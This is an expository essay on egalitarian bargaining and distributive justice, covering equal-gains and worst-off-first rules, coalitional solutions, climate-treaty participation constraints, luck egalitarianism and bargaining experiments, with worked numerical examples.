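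This hardly helps equal gains. Ben is better off at (7.99, 12.01) than without an agreement, and that outcome is far closer to equality than (5, 15). (If welfare is perfectly divisible, McClennen's rule selects no outcome here, because there is always a more equal one, such as (7.999, 12.001).) Michael Moehler objects that people who follow McClennen's rule are not simply pursuing their own interests, because moral considerations constrain what they count as rational. The objection seems right. A self-interested Ben would ask why he should settle for a gain of a hundredth of a unit when Ana would rather take 3 than go without an agreement. But he could ask the same question about (5, 15), since Ana would also accept 2.01.

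A better reason to leave Ben a margin is that the arbitrator may be wrong about his baseline. Suppose the arbitrator has underestimated it and it is really 12.5. Ben then refuses (8, 12), which leaves Ana with 2, but he would still accept (5, 15). Equal gains make the smallest gain as large as possible, which also maximises the error the agreement can survive, whoever's baseline is wrong. Here the arbitrator could be wrong about both baselines by up to 3 units without losing the agreement.

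An egalitarian can allow for this without equalizing gains. If the arbitrator is sure that his estimates are within 1 unit of the truth, he can offer (7, 13), which Ben will accept even in the worst case. Safety requires (5, 15) only when the possible error reaches 3 units. The argument therefore favours equal gains when the surplus is small compared with the uncertainty about the baselines. In the version with 100 units to share, (50, 50) leaves both people so far above their baselines that small errors make no difference.

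### Reasons to cooperate fully

People can also accept an agreement and then not cooperate fully. Eva, for instance, lost a unit under Nash's rule when the limit on Finn's welfare disappeared. If she alone knows how to remove that limit, she will keep quiet about it. Under equal gains, removing the limit raises her welfare from 4 units to 5, so she has a reason to tell him.

Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, generalised this. They showed that when group members pursue their own interests and can control how far they cooperate, they cooperate fully if and only if the rule is monotonic. A rule is monotonic if no member of a coalition ends up with less when the coalition gains new options (Kalai 2007, *Games in Coalitional Form*). Samet and Kalai also showed that, given some other weak axioms, the only monotonic rules are their *egalitarian solutions*,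 which extend equal gains to groups whose subgroups can cooperate separately.

This is a good argument for equal gains over Nash's rule and its relatives. The solutions John Harsanyi and Lloyd Shapley proposed for such groups give the same answer as Nash's rule in simple bargaining, and Samet (1985) notes in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions* that they are not monotonic.

But for Ana and Ben, the worst-off-first rule is monotonic too. Each person gets the common level or their own baseline, whichever is higher, and new options can raise the common level but not lower it. The rule also respects the baselines and meets every condition in Kalai's 1977 theorem except translation invariance.

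Monotonicity ensures that nobody loses by cooperating more, but it doesn't ensure that everyone gains. Under the worst-off-first rule, Ben gets nothing from the first 10 units of surplus, because they all go to Ana to bring her up to 12. If he has to work harder to raise the surplus from 6 to 8, and the arbitrator can't observe his effort, he won't do it. Equal gains would give him half of the increase.

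Rewarding effort still doesn't require equal gains. Suppose whoever produces an extra unit of surplus gives up the equivalent of 0.4 units in unobserved effort. Ana and Ben will both keep working as long as each gets at least 40 percent of what is added. Dividing the 6 units 60 to 40 in Ana's favour is therefore enough, and leaves Ana with 5.6 and Ben with 14.4. If the effort is less burdensome, Ana's share can be larger.

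Another disadvantage of the worst-off-first rule, which protects people's baselines and gives everything else to the worst-off, is that it gives the better-off a strong reason to build up their baselines in advance. If Ben raises his baseline from 12 to 14, the result moves from (8, 12) to (6, 14), so he would sacrifice up to 2 units to raise it, twice as much as under equal gains. This matters only if the baselines aren't already settled, for example if Ben can still build fences.

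Self-interest may support equal gains in other ways. Bovens (1987), in *On arguments from self-interest for the Nash solution*, examined such arguments for both Nash's rule and Kalai's. But an argument from self-interest for (5, 15) must show more than that each person gains, because each also gains at (5.6, 14.4) and (4, 16).

### When a group can walk out

So far only individuals have been able to refuse. If two or more people can leave together, they may refuse equal gains. Suppose Eva, Finn and Grace each have a baseline of 0. Eva and Finn can produce 10 units without Grace, all three can produce 12, and no other pair can produce anything. Equal gains over the individual baselines give everyone 4. Eva and Finn then get 8 between them, so they would do better to leave and share the 10 they can produce together.

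Samet and Kalai's egalitarian solution takes the pair into account by giving the members of each possible group an equal *dividend*, as Samet explains. Eva and Finn first get 5 each as a pair, and then all three people split the remaining 2 units equally. Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, instead look for the most equal division that no group will reject.

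| Rule | Eva | Finn | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains over individual baselines | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Samet and Kalai | 5.67 | 5.67 | 0.67 |
| Dutta and Ray | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Nobody has a reason to leave under the last two divisions. Choosing between them is like choosing between (5, 15) and (8, 12), the two rules' answers for Ana and Ben. If all three people could produce 3 more units together, for a total of 15, Dutta and Ray's solution would give the additional units to Grace, and the division would be (5, 5, 5). *Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games* (2021) uses this way of sharing increases to characterize the solution, for cases in which a person adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

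In other cases, Samet and Kalai's rule can itself give a group a reason to leave. Suppose Eva owns a machine that produces 12 units and needs one operator, who can be either Finn or Grace. The rule first splits the 12 units Eva and Finn could produce together, giving them 6 each, and then does the same for Eva and Grace. These shares total 24 units, but the machine produces only 12, so the rule takes 4 back from each of the three. Eva ends with 8 and the others with 2 each. Eva and Finn therefore get 10 units between them, but they could produce 12 without Grace, so they would leave.

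The only division that no pair can improve on gives Eva all 12 units, because Finn and Grace can always undercut each other. Dutta and Ray's solution doesn't exist in this case. They let a group leave only for a division that their egalitarian rule would select for it, so a pair that left would have to split its 12 units equally. Any division that gives Eva more than 6 is therefore acceptable, but there is always a more equal one that gives her slightly less and still more than 6, so no acceptable division is the most equal.

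The game theorist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that in groups of five or more, no monotonic rule can always choose a division that every subgroup accepts whenever one exists. So in larger groups, a rule that gives every subgroup enough to stay whenever possible can also give some members a reason to contribute less than they could.

### What consent justifies

Ana would accept (2.1, 17.9) if the alternative were 2. If her consent made terms fair, (2.1, 17.9) would be as fair as (5, 15) or (8, 12). But like Sen's unemployed worker, she may consent only because having no agreement is so bad for her. Requiring voluntary participation also protects Ana much less than Ben. No egalitarian rule would leave her with less than 2, but the requirement rules out (10, 10) because Ben would get less than his 12.

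A practical reply is that if nobody can make Ben accept (10, 10), insisting on it leaves Ana with 2, so an egalitarian who cares about how she fares should settle for something Ben will accept. This is convincing, but it supports (8, 12) rather than (5, 15). It treats Ben's refusal as a limit on what the group can achieve, like poor soil, and maximin already applies within such limits.

Dutta and Ray imagine a society whose members believe in equality and choose its rules before they know what each will own, but expect to act selfishly afterwards. The members' ideal is still equality of final amounts, but the need for voluntary participation limits how far they can apply it.

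Unlike poor soil, Ben's refusal is a choice he could change. He may be bluffing, or he may come to think that he owes Ana more. If he cites his own unwillingness as the reason fairer terms are impossible, he is like Cohen's surgeon, who holds out for extra pay. An arbitrator may have to give in to him without agreeing that he is entitled to the result.

The argument also has little force where a legitimate authority exists. Parliaments tax people who would rather not pay, and most of us don't think each taxpayer should have a veto. States negotiating with one another have no such authority over them.

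### Climate treaties

No world government exists to make a large emitter cut its emissions. According to Bernstein's *No Justice in Climate Policy?*, several theorists have concluded that at least some demands of justice must give way to strategy. The lawyers Eric Posner and David Weisbach argued this in their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice*. They require a treaty to be efficient for the world as a whole and to satisfy *International Paretianism*, under which "all states must believe themselves better off by their lights" (quoted in Bernstein). They present the second requirement as a pragmatic constraint.

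In *International Paretianism*, Posner and Weisbach (2013) say that the principle rules out nearly all the major proposals for a climate treaty. They urge people who debate climate justice to stop trying to use such a treaty to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth. According to *David Weisbach*, a page by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), they strongly favour efforts to improve economic justice but want to keep them out of the treaty.

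A simple case shows what the constraint allows. A rich emitter can cut its emissions for \$30 billion a year. The cuts would spare it \$10 billion in damage and spare a poor coastal country \$90 billion. The emitter would lose \$20 billion without payment, so the coastal country has to pay it to make the cuts. The table gives the payment and each country's gain in billions of dollars a year.

| Treaty | Payment to emitter | Emitter's gain | Coastal country's gain |
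|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts without payment | 0 | −20 | 90 |
| Worst-off first | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Equal gains in money | 55 | 35 | 35 |
| Equal gains in welfare | 76 | 56 | 14 |

The last row is based on the assumption that a dollar adds four times as much welfare in the poor country, so a gain of \$14 billion there equals a gain of \$56 billion in the rich one. The treaty that equalizes gains in welfare is the worst of these for the poor country, for the same reason that Sen's worker got a low wage under that rule. An egalitarian who has to satisfy Posner and Weisbach's constraint would do much better to keep the payment near \$20 billion.

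The constraint excludes treaties that leave the emitter worse off, but it allows nearly all of the \$70 billion to go to the poorer side, so negotiators don't have to ignore the distribution of wealth. To conclude that a treaty shouldn't redistribute at all, Posner and Weisbach must also claim that states will insist on as much of the gain as their bargaining power allows. They concede that this is an open empirical question and that concern for fairness might lead some states to accept less.

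The phrase "by their lights" makes the constraint harder to apply. If a state counts fairness among its interests, a treaty that costs it money may still satisfy the constraint. A poor state may likewise consider itself worse off under a profitable treaty that it finds insulting. If only wealth and security count, the constraint is stricter but describes actual governments less well. Governments' views of their interests also change, as when the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and then, after a change of president, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025.

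A treaty that benefits every country may still not get every country to join. Suppose ten countries can each make cuts that cost the country making them 3 units and benefit each of the ten by 1. If all ten make the cuts, each gains 7. But a country that stays out while the other nine go ahead gains 9. Every country is better off with the treaty than without it, but each would rather let the others act. The treaty needs a penalty for staying out, or a rule that the others stop cutting if one leaves.

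Critics also object to paying polluters. A poor country that pays \$20 billion to avoid \$90 billion of damage is in Ana's position. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that all states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they haven't joined the climate treaties. If so, the emitter isn't entitled to a baseline in which it keeps polluting. But the opinion isn't binding, and the emitter can still refuse to sign.

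Some economic models of climate policy protect the present distribution of income in a different way. A model that adds up welfare across regions will tend to recommend large transfers to poor ones, because an extra dollar does more good there. To prevent this, modellers often use *Negishi weights*, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. The weight on each region's welfare is the inverse of what an extra dollar adds to it:

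$$w_i = \frac{1}{u_i'(c_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is income per person. Suppose welfare is the logarithm of income, and two regions with equal populations have incomes of \$40,000 and \$4,000 per person. An extra dollar then adds ten times as much welfare in the poor region, but that region's weight is a tenth as large, so a dollar counts equally in both. Losing 1 percent of income counts ten times as much in the rich region, because it is ten times as many dollars.

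The weights don't secure voluntary participation, though modellers can defend them as realistic because rich countries aren't going to share their incomes equally. Under these weights, the emitter's cuts count as worthwhile because they cost \$30 billion and save \$100 billion, even if nobody compensates the emitter for its net loss of \$20 billion and it therefore has a reason to refuse. A project that cost the coastal country \$15 billion and gave the emitter \$20 billion would also count as worthwhile, although the coastal country would have a reason to refuse it.

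## Responsibility and compensation, 1981 to the present

Ben's lead over Ana at the baseline can come partly from luck and partly from choice, which the examples so far have not distinguished. Suppose 4 units of his 10-unit lead come from the better soil he inherited, and 6 come from the longer hours he works. The equal-gains rule preserves the whole lead and gives (5, 15), while the equal-levels rule removes all of it and gives (10, 10). Someone who thinks people should keep what they work for, but not what they inherit, would preserve only the 6 units that come from work and choose (7, 13).

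Equalizing levels where luck made the difference and gains where choice did seems to settle the dispute between the two rules. It works here because soil and hours add separate amounts to Ben's harvest. But if better soil makes each hour of work more productive, part of his lead comes from both at once, and no division of that part fully satisfies both ideas.

### Luck egalitarianism

In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin built a theory of equality around the distinction between luck and choice. According to a review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), he wanted the distribution of resources to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". He would let people have more because they invest instead of consuming or choose more profitable work, but not because they have greater natural gifts.

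Choices also involve luck, which Dworkin divided into two kinds. He defined *option luck* as "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out" (quoted in Knight 2013, *Luck Egalitarianism*). *Brute luck* is the outcome of risks that people didn't take deliberately. Someone whose shares fall has bad option luck, and someone struck by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Dworkin thought that equality requires compensation only for brute luck, provided that people had equal resources when they chose their gambles.

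To decide how much compensation a disabled person should get, he asked what insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of disability. John Roemer objected that such insurance can make disabled people worse off. Suppose Carla and Dev have 20 units of income between them, and one of them will have a disability that uses up two thirds of that person's share. They choose a policy before they know which of them it will be. If welfare is the square root of the income left after care, and they want the highest expected welfare, they will agree to give the disabled person 5 units and the other person 15. Maximin over welfare would give the disabled person 15 and the other person 5. More cautious people would buy more generous cover, but compensation would then depend on attitudes to risk. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022) makes the more basic objection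 that nobody actually chose the policy, so it can't turn bad brute luck into option luck.

Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen revised the theory in 1989. Arneson proposed *equal opportunity for welfare*, under which people start with equally good prospects of satisfying their preferences, and later inequalities are acceptable if they result from voluntary choice or negligence. Cohen argued in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that egalitarians should try to remove the influence of exploitation and brute luck. He compared two people who each need twice the normal income to reach the same welfare, one because he shops at an expensive London grocer rather than bother to walk to the market, and the other because he needs kidney dialysis. Cohen thought it exploitative to make others pay for the shopper's waste, but he saw no egalitarian objection to paying for the dialysis.

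Cohen also criticized Dworkin for holding people responsible for tastes they never chose. He thought Arneson's measure was too narrow, because a cheerful person who can't walk should get a wheelchair even if he has excellent prospects of happiness without one. Cohen therefore proposed *equal access to advantage*, which counts both welfare and resources. Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of these theories, named them *luck egalitarianism* in 1999.

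### Compensation and natural reward

In the 1990s economists turned the distinction into conditions on taxes and transfers. Roemer published a theory of equal opportunity in 1993, Marc Fleurbaey studied how to compensate people for handicaps from 1994, and Walter Bossert formulated a simple model of income redistribution in 1995. The article *Equality and responsibility* identifies two principles behind many of the arguments:

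- *Compensation*: people who are equal in what they are responsible for should end equally well off.
- *Natural reward*: people with the same unchosen circumstances should receive the same transfer.

If people are responsible for their effort but not for their talent, the principle of compensation requires that people who make the same effort have equal incomes after transfers. This applies the equal-levels rule within each effort group. The principle of natural reward requires that people with the same talent receive equal transfers. A transfer is a gain over market income, so this applies the equal-gains rule within each talent group, with market income as the baseline.

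Each of the original rules satisfies one principle and can violate the other. Equalizing everyone's final income achieves full compensation, but it takes more from hard workers than from equally talented people who work less. Giving everyone the same transfer satisfies natural reward, but it doesn't compensate anyone for a lack of talent.

Heath describes a similar choice about the social contract. The contract can give people equal gains from cooperation and leave in place the inequalities that result from their natural endowments, or it can also compensate people for poor endowments. Dworkin and Arneson favour such compensation. Gauthier rejects it, and Heath argues that Rawls does too, because Rawls wanted only to keep natural talent from determining people's shares of social goods.

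### Why the principles conflict

Suppose income is talent multiplied by effort. Each of four people has a different combination of talent (1 or 3) and effort (1 or 2), so they earn 1, 2, 3 and 6. The government can redistribute this income but cannot add to it.

At effort 1, the less talented person earns 1 and the more talented person earns 3. To equalize their incomes, the government must give the less talented person a transfer 2 units larger than the other's, counting a tax as a negative transfer. At effort 2, the incomes are 2 and 6, so the transfers must differ by 4. But natural reward requires equally talented people to receive the same transfer, whatever their effort. The difference between the two transfers would then have to be both 2 and 4, so no scheme satisfies both principles.

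The two principles conflict because income is talent multiplied by effort. If income were talent plus effort, the four would earn 2, 3, 4 and 5. Taking 1 from each talented person and giving it to a less talented one would produce 3, 4, 3 and 4, which satisfies both principles. *Compensation and responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet 2006) shows that in models of this kind the two principles are compatible only when circumstances and effort contribute to income separately.

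The less talented hard worker earns 4 units less than his talented counterpart, partly because each unit of his effort produces less. The economist Bertil Tungodden has argued that a transfer based only on the gap between them at low effort leaves some of his bad luck uncorrected. A defender of natural reward can reply that the worker chose to work hard knowing what it would pay. That reply seems weak, because he didn't choose his lower rate of pay.

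The objection to full compensation is more convincing where the difference reflects preferences. Suppose two people have the same minor disability, and one minds it much more because of the hobbies she has chosen. Full compensation gives her more money than the other person. Fleurbaey and Maniquet note that one may object to accepting both people's estimates of the same handicap, and may want society to use a single estimate.

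### Two compromises

Economists have proposed two kinds of scheme that satisfy one principle fully and the other in a special case. The *egalitarian-equivalent* scheme adapts Pazner and Schmeidler's method for dividing goods, with a reference talent in place of the reference bundle. Each person gets what she would earn with the reference talent at her actual effort, plus or minus an equal share of any surplus or deficit. With a reference talent of 2, low effort earns 2 and high effort earns 4. Everyone's amounts add up to the 12 units available, so no adjustment is needed.

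Under *conditional equality*, the government sets transfers that would equalize incomes if everyone made the same reference effort. With a reference effort of 1, the less talented would earn 1 and the talented 3, so the government takes 1 unit from each talented person and gives 1 to each less talented person, whatever their actual effort.

| Talent, effort | Market income | Egalitarian-equivalent (transfer) | Conditional equality (transfer) |
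|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 (+1) | 2 (+1) |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 4 (+2) | 3 (+1) |
| 3, 1 | 3 | 2 (−1) | 2 (−1) |
| 3, 2 | 6 | 4 (−2) | 5 (−1) |

The egalitarian-equivalent scheme achieves full compensation, since final income depends only on effort. It violates natural reward, because it gives a larger transfer to the less talented person who works hard than to the one who works less. Conditional equality satisfies natural reward but compensates fully only at the reference effort; at effort 2, the talented person still ends up 2 units ahead.

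The results of either scheme depend on the reference chosen. With a reference effort of 2, conditional equality gives the four people 3, 4, 1 and 4. The talented person who works little then has a third as much as the less talented person who makes the same effort. With a reference talent of 1, the egalitarian-equivalent scheme gives them 2.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the hard workers end only 1 unit ahead instead of 2. Alexander Cappelen and Tungodden found an argument for this low reference. When the reference talent is 2 and a less talented person raises his effort from 1 to 2, he produces 1 more unit but the scheme credits him with 2, so the others have to contribute. The lowest talent is the only reference that ensures nobody loses when someone else works harder. Egalitarians who want to reward effort generously will see the smaller reward for hard work as a serious drawback.

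The schemes also affect work differently. Conditional equality lets people keep everything they add by working more. Under the egalitarian-equivalent scheme with a reference talent of 2, a second unit of effort earns anyone 2 units of income, and all four people share the resulting surplus or deficit equally. A talented person who makes this effort produces 3 more units but gains 2.25, while a less talented person produces 1 more but gains 1.75. If people need 2.5 units of income to make up for the extra effort, talented people won't make it, even though they would produce 3. If people need 1.5, less talented people will make it, even though they produce only 1.

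But conditional equality taxes people for talent they may not use. A talented person who stopped working would still owe a tax, and could pay it only by going back to work. Peffer discusses this problem, which Dworkin called the "slavery of the talented", and favours letting talented people benefit from their gifts while requiring them to transfer some of their income to others. The egalitarian-equivalent scheme with a reference talent of 2 has a milder version of this problem. If the talented hard worker stopped, the other three would produce 6 units but the scheme would credit them with 8. The person who stopped would owe a quarter of the 2-unit deficit, or half a unit, compared with a tax of 1 under conditional equality.

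Both schemes need information that tax authorities rarely have. An income of 6 could come from talent 3 and effort 2 or from talent 2 and effort 3. The authority can apply conditional equality if it can observe talent, and the egalitarian-equivalent scheme if it can observe effort. If it observes only incomes, it can't reliably apply either.

### Weaker versions of natural reward

In this example, the incomes 2, 4, 2 and 4 satisfy a weaker version of natural reward. The two people who make little effort earn 4 units between them before transfers and have 4 afterwards, and the two who make more effort earn 8 and keep 8, so nothing passes from one group to the other. Fleurbaey and Maniquet consider this condition reasonable only if talent and effort are independent. If most hard workers had little talent, it would be acceptable to give hard workers as a group more than they earned. *Les théories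 de l'égalité des opportunités de Fleurbaey et de Roemer*, which tries to reconcile Fleurbaey's and Roemer's theories, proposes another version, "reward on average", and finds it compatible with compensation under quite general conditions.

One could also require only that nobody pays into the tax system while someone with the same talent receives money from it. The incomes 2, 4, 2 and 4 meet this condition too, but it can be impossible to meet when people have more than one talent. In an example adapted from one of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's proofs, two people can earn 2 units a day by writing and 1 by carpentry, and two others can earn 1 by writing and 2 by carpentry. In each pair, one person writes for two days and does carpentry for one, while the other does the reverse. The person in each pair who spends more time on their better skill earns 5, and the other earns 4.

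Full compensation requires equal incomes for the two people who mainly write, and likewise for the two who mainly do carpentry. If no income is transferred between these two groups, everyone ends up with 4.5. The natural writer who writes then pays half a unit, while the natural writer who does carpentry receives half a unit. Every other scheme of full compensation also makes one person pay while another with the same talents receives, because whether a talent is an advantage depends on what its owner chooses to do.

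Some theorists reject natural reward. Compensation alone doesn't determine how much society should reward effort, since incomes of 3, 3, 3 and 3 satisfy it, and so do 0, 6, 0 and 6. Roemer proposes maximizing total welfare once society has dealt with the effects of luck. Fleurbaey and Maniquet give an example in which effort makes people better at turning resources into welfare. A neutral policy leaves those who make little effort with a welfare of 6 and those who make more with 18. Moving resources to the hard workers changes these to 3 and 27. Both policies fully compensate people for their social background, and the second has the higher total, but it widens a gap that people's choices had already created. Fleurbaey and Maniquet found no philosopher who explicitly defended giving people extra resources because their effort makes them better at turning resources into welfare.

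### Where choice ends and luck begins

If people are responsible for nothing, they don't differ in anything they are responsible for, so the principle of compensation gives each of the four people 3 units. If they are responsible for everything, including their talents, they don't differ in unchosen circumstances, so the principle of natural reward gives everyone the same transfer. That transfer is zero because there is no extra income to distribute, and the incomes stay at 1, 2, 3 and 6. The choice between equal levels and equal gains can therefore depend entirely on what people are held responsible for.

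Arneson and Cohen leave this line to the philosophy of free will. Knight explains that their theories don't assume anyone has free will. Arneson accepts that if determinism is true and rules out responsibility, equal opportunity for welfare requires the same as equal welfare. This is consistent but makes tax policy depend on a question philosophers haven't settled. Dworkin preferred to rely on the distinction people already use in their own lives, since even someone convinced that free will is an illusion can't help treating some things as choices.

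Ordinary judgment is less helpful in intermediate cases. Cohen's example is a grumpy person who needs extra resources to become a little cheerful, and whom we often can't tell whether to blame or pity. Smoking raises a similar difficulty. According to *Egalitarianism, option luck*, Dworkin suggested that sick smokers may have taken an unsuccessful gamble, but acknowledged that the difference between option luck and brute luck may be a matter of degree.

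Roemer proposed a practical method in which society decides which circumstances count as luck, groups people by those circumstances, and compares each person's effort with that of others in the same group. Suppose students from rich families typically study for 20 hours a week and students from poor families for 10. A poor student who studies for 10 hours then counts as having made the same effort as a rich student who studies for 20, because both are in the middle of their groups. This avoids blaming students for the habits of the people around them. But it treats every average difference between groups as luck and every difference within a group as choice. If one student from a poor family studies less than another because of illness, the method wrongly holds the ill student responsible unless health is one of the circumstances that define the groups.

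### The imprudent and the unlucky

Anderson's best-known objection is that luck egalitarians would abandon people who make bad choices. If an uninsured driver carelessly causes a crash and is badly injured, his injuries are bad option luck, so luck egalitarianism gives him no claim to treatment. She also discusses people, usually women, who look after children or sick relatives without pay. Luck egalitarians seem to regard their poverty as chosen.

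The reply about carers is strong. Knight reports that several philosophers trace carers' poverty to a sexist division of labour, which gives women worse options from the start. Arneson's theory requires that people have equally good options, so it supports compensating carers.

Luck egalitarians can justify helping the driver by appealing to other values. Cohen presented his theory as a claim about what people should have equal amounts of, subject to limits set by other values, so compassion can justify sending an ambulance even if equality doesn't. Dworkin thought that a good society would have a public health scheme to protect people from such disasters. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that a theory of equality based on choice isn't enough by itself.

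A better reply starts from the compensation principle. Suppose 100 people drive equally carelessly and one of them crashes, at a cost of \$50,000. The injured driver is no more responsible than the other 99, so the principle requires them all to end equally well off. Each should pay \$500, and the injured driver should get treatment. A tobacco tax that pays for smokers' medical care works similarly, since smokers pay for the risk they take and not for the illness some of them get. This arrangement holds people responsible for their choices without letting chance decide how severe the penalty is. It conflicts with Dworkin's view that gamblers should bear their own losses. That view seems right for people who bet for fun, since pooling all the winnings and losses would defeat the purpose of betting, but few drivers want to gamble with their health.

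Heath points out that compensation for bad brute luck is limited too, since welfare states usually provide particular services rather than cash and don't try to make up for every disadvantage. They offer dialysis to people with kidney failure, but they don't hold a lottery to decide which healthy people must give up a kidney. He takes this as evidence that most people don't believe in full compensation. The absence of a kidney lottery doesn't show that, because one can believe that sick people deserve full compensation and still deny that anyone may take organs to provide it. Limits on spending are better evidence for his view, although they may also reflect the cost to taxpayers.

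### Equal status

Anderson's other objections concern how the state treats the people it helps. If it pays people because they are untalented or ugly, it expresses pity for them and implies that they are inferior. Officials also have to investigate people's lives to find out who deserves help. Unemployed people may have to show that they tried and failed to find work, which is humiliating. *Relational egalitarians* such as Anderson think that equality is mainly about ending social hierarchies, so that people can deal with one another as equals.

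Arneson replies that compensation is meant to help people who are badly off through no fault of their own, and doesn't depend on ranking anyone's worth. He adds that humiliation and intrusion reduce welfare, so a theory concerned with welfare already counts them as harms. Cohen likewise imagines an official from the "Ministry of Equality" asking whether you are unusually happy today. He treats the intrusion as a reason not to pursue equality of welfare fully, but not as evidence that it is the wrong kind of equality.

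These replies successfully defend the theory, but they suggest that governments should rarely apply it person by person. A government can often reduce the effects of luck without judging anyone, for example by taxing inheritances or giving more money to schools in poor districts. Such policies are less precise than the two compromise schemes, but they don't require anyone to prove that she lacks talent.

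Relational equality leaves much of the distribution undecided. A relational egalitarian would condemn Ben for forcing Ana to work in his fields even if both ended with 10 units. Once he stops, they still have to divide what they produce. Equal status rules out divisions so unequal that Ben could dominate Ana again, but it may allow both (7, 13) and (10, 10). If it does, whether Ben should keep a lead of 6 units depends on whether he should benefit from his longer hours.

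## What people choose in experiments and surveys, 1974 to the present

Arguments about equality often appeal to what most people would consider fair. Since the 1970s, economists and psychologists have tested these claims by having people divide money or asking them how others should divide something. Many of these studies can't distinguish equal gains from equal levels, because both people get nothing if they fail to agree. The more useful studies give one person a better baseline than the other.

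Suppose Eva and Finn are students in an experiment and can share £10. The table shows what three rules recommend for two pairs of baselines, with Eva's amount first.

| Baselines | Equal gains | Equal shares | Worst-off first |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 and £4 | £3.50 and £6.50 | £5 and £5 | £5 and £5 |
| £2 and £6 | £3 and £7 | £5 and £5 | £4 and £6 |

Equal shares are the closest laboratory equivalent to equal levels of welfare, but only a rough match, because the experimenter knows what Eva and Finn earn in the session and usually nothing about how well off they are otherwise. Equal shares also give them equal gains in money over what they had when they arrived. A student who insists on £5 may therefore accept equal gains and reject only the baseline the experimenter assigned.

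### Early tests with nothing to fall back on

In 1974 Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen published a test of Nash's conditions in which pairs of students divided a dollar. In one version, one student could receive at most 60 cents. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen recount in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (2018) that pairs split the dollar equally with and without this limit. Nash's rule and equal gains both predict an equal split in the limited version, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution predicts 37.5 cents for the student with the limit and 62.5 for the other.

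Nydegger and Owen also had pairs divide chips that were worth twice as much to one student as to the other. Nash's rule is scale-invariant, so it predicts an equal division of the chips. The students chose equal amounts of money instead.

Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf found in 1979 that how people divide gains depends on what they know about each other's prizes. Their subjects divided lottery tickets, each giving its holder a chance at a personal prize, and in some pairs one prize was three times as large as the other. Subjects who knew only their own prize divided the tickets about equally. When both knew both prizes, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, so the person with the smaller prize got more tickets. People compared their results when they could, as both egalitarian rules require. But pairs who failed to agree got nothing in either experiment, so neither shows whether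 people would have respected an unequal baseline.

### Splitting the difference and dealing me out

In 1991, Ken Binmore, Peter Morgan, Avner Shaked and John Sutton used unequal baselines to compare two predictions, which they called "split the difference" and "deal me out". Split the difference means equal gains. Under deal me out, each person gets half unless one could get more than half by leaving, in which case that person gets exactly what leaving would pay. When two people share money, deal me out is the same as the worst-off-first rule.

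The experiment had two versions. In one, a player could leave and collect the outside payment. In the other, the players collected it only if the talks broke down by chance. Game theory predicts different agreements in the two versions. If Finn can leave with £4, his threat to do so isn't credible while Eva is offering £5, so his option has no effect. If the talks may collapse at any moment, the £4 reduces his loss from a collapse, even if he would never choose to leave, so he can hold out for more.

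The agreements broadly followed these predictions. Deal me out fit them better when players could choose to leave, and splitting the difference fit them better when breakdown came by chance. This pattern makes sense if people are responding to bargaining power. It is hard to explain as a belief about justice, because how talks end has no obvious bearing on how much of his lead Finn deserves to keep.

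Changing the voting rule is another way to separate power from fairness. The University of Nottingham describes a model by Miller, Montero and Vanberg of groups whose members have unequal baselines. If everyone must agree, a higher baseline always raises a member's expected payoff. If a majority is enough, a high baseline can lower it, because the others leave out the member who would want the most in return for support. Someone who thought people were entitled to keep their lead would have no reason to change their mind when the voting rule changed.

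### How much of the lead survives

In two experiments, the economists Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich measured how strongly agreements respond to the baseline. Under equal gains, Finn's payment rises by half of any increase in his own baseline and falls by half of any increase in Eva's, so the sizes of the two effects add up to 1. Under equal shares, they add up to 0. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also predict 1 when people care only about their own money and are neutral towards risk, so the measure can't show which of these three rules people follow.

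In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich 2013), a computer drew new unequal baselines in each round. Agreements responded to these baselines about half as much as the theory predicts, in early and late rounds alike, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference. Risk aversion doesn't explain the weak response, because in the standard models it leaves the predicted total response unchanged or increases it. A simple model in which people also care about each other's earnings fits the main results.

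These baselines were always between 5 and 45 percent of the total, so an equal split never left anyone worse off than disagreement. For the second experiment, reported in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) recruited 176 people at the University of Aberdeen to bargain over £10. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person's baseline was above £5, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than disagreement. In some pairs, both people made a single demand at the same time and received their baselines if the demands added up to more than £10. Other pairs had two minutes to exchange offers. The table gives the estimated response among pairs that agreed.

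| Baselines | Single demands | Free offers |
|---|---|---|
| Both below half | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| One above half | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Only the last estimate is statistically compatible with 1. Equal splits made up 54 percent of agreements with single demands and 42 percent of those with free offers when both baselines were below half. When one baseline was above half, the shares fell to 5 and 8 percent.

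Coordination probably explains much of the low response with single demands. If Eva has to guess what Finn will ask for, £5 is an obvious guess, and both may demand it just to avoid a costly mismatch. With free offers, they can find another division without that risk. Equal splits are therefore weaker evidence of a preference for equality than they seem, although they remained common with free offers.

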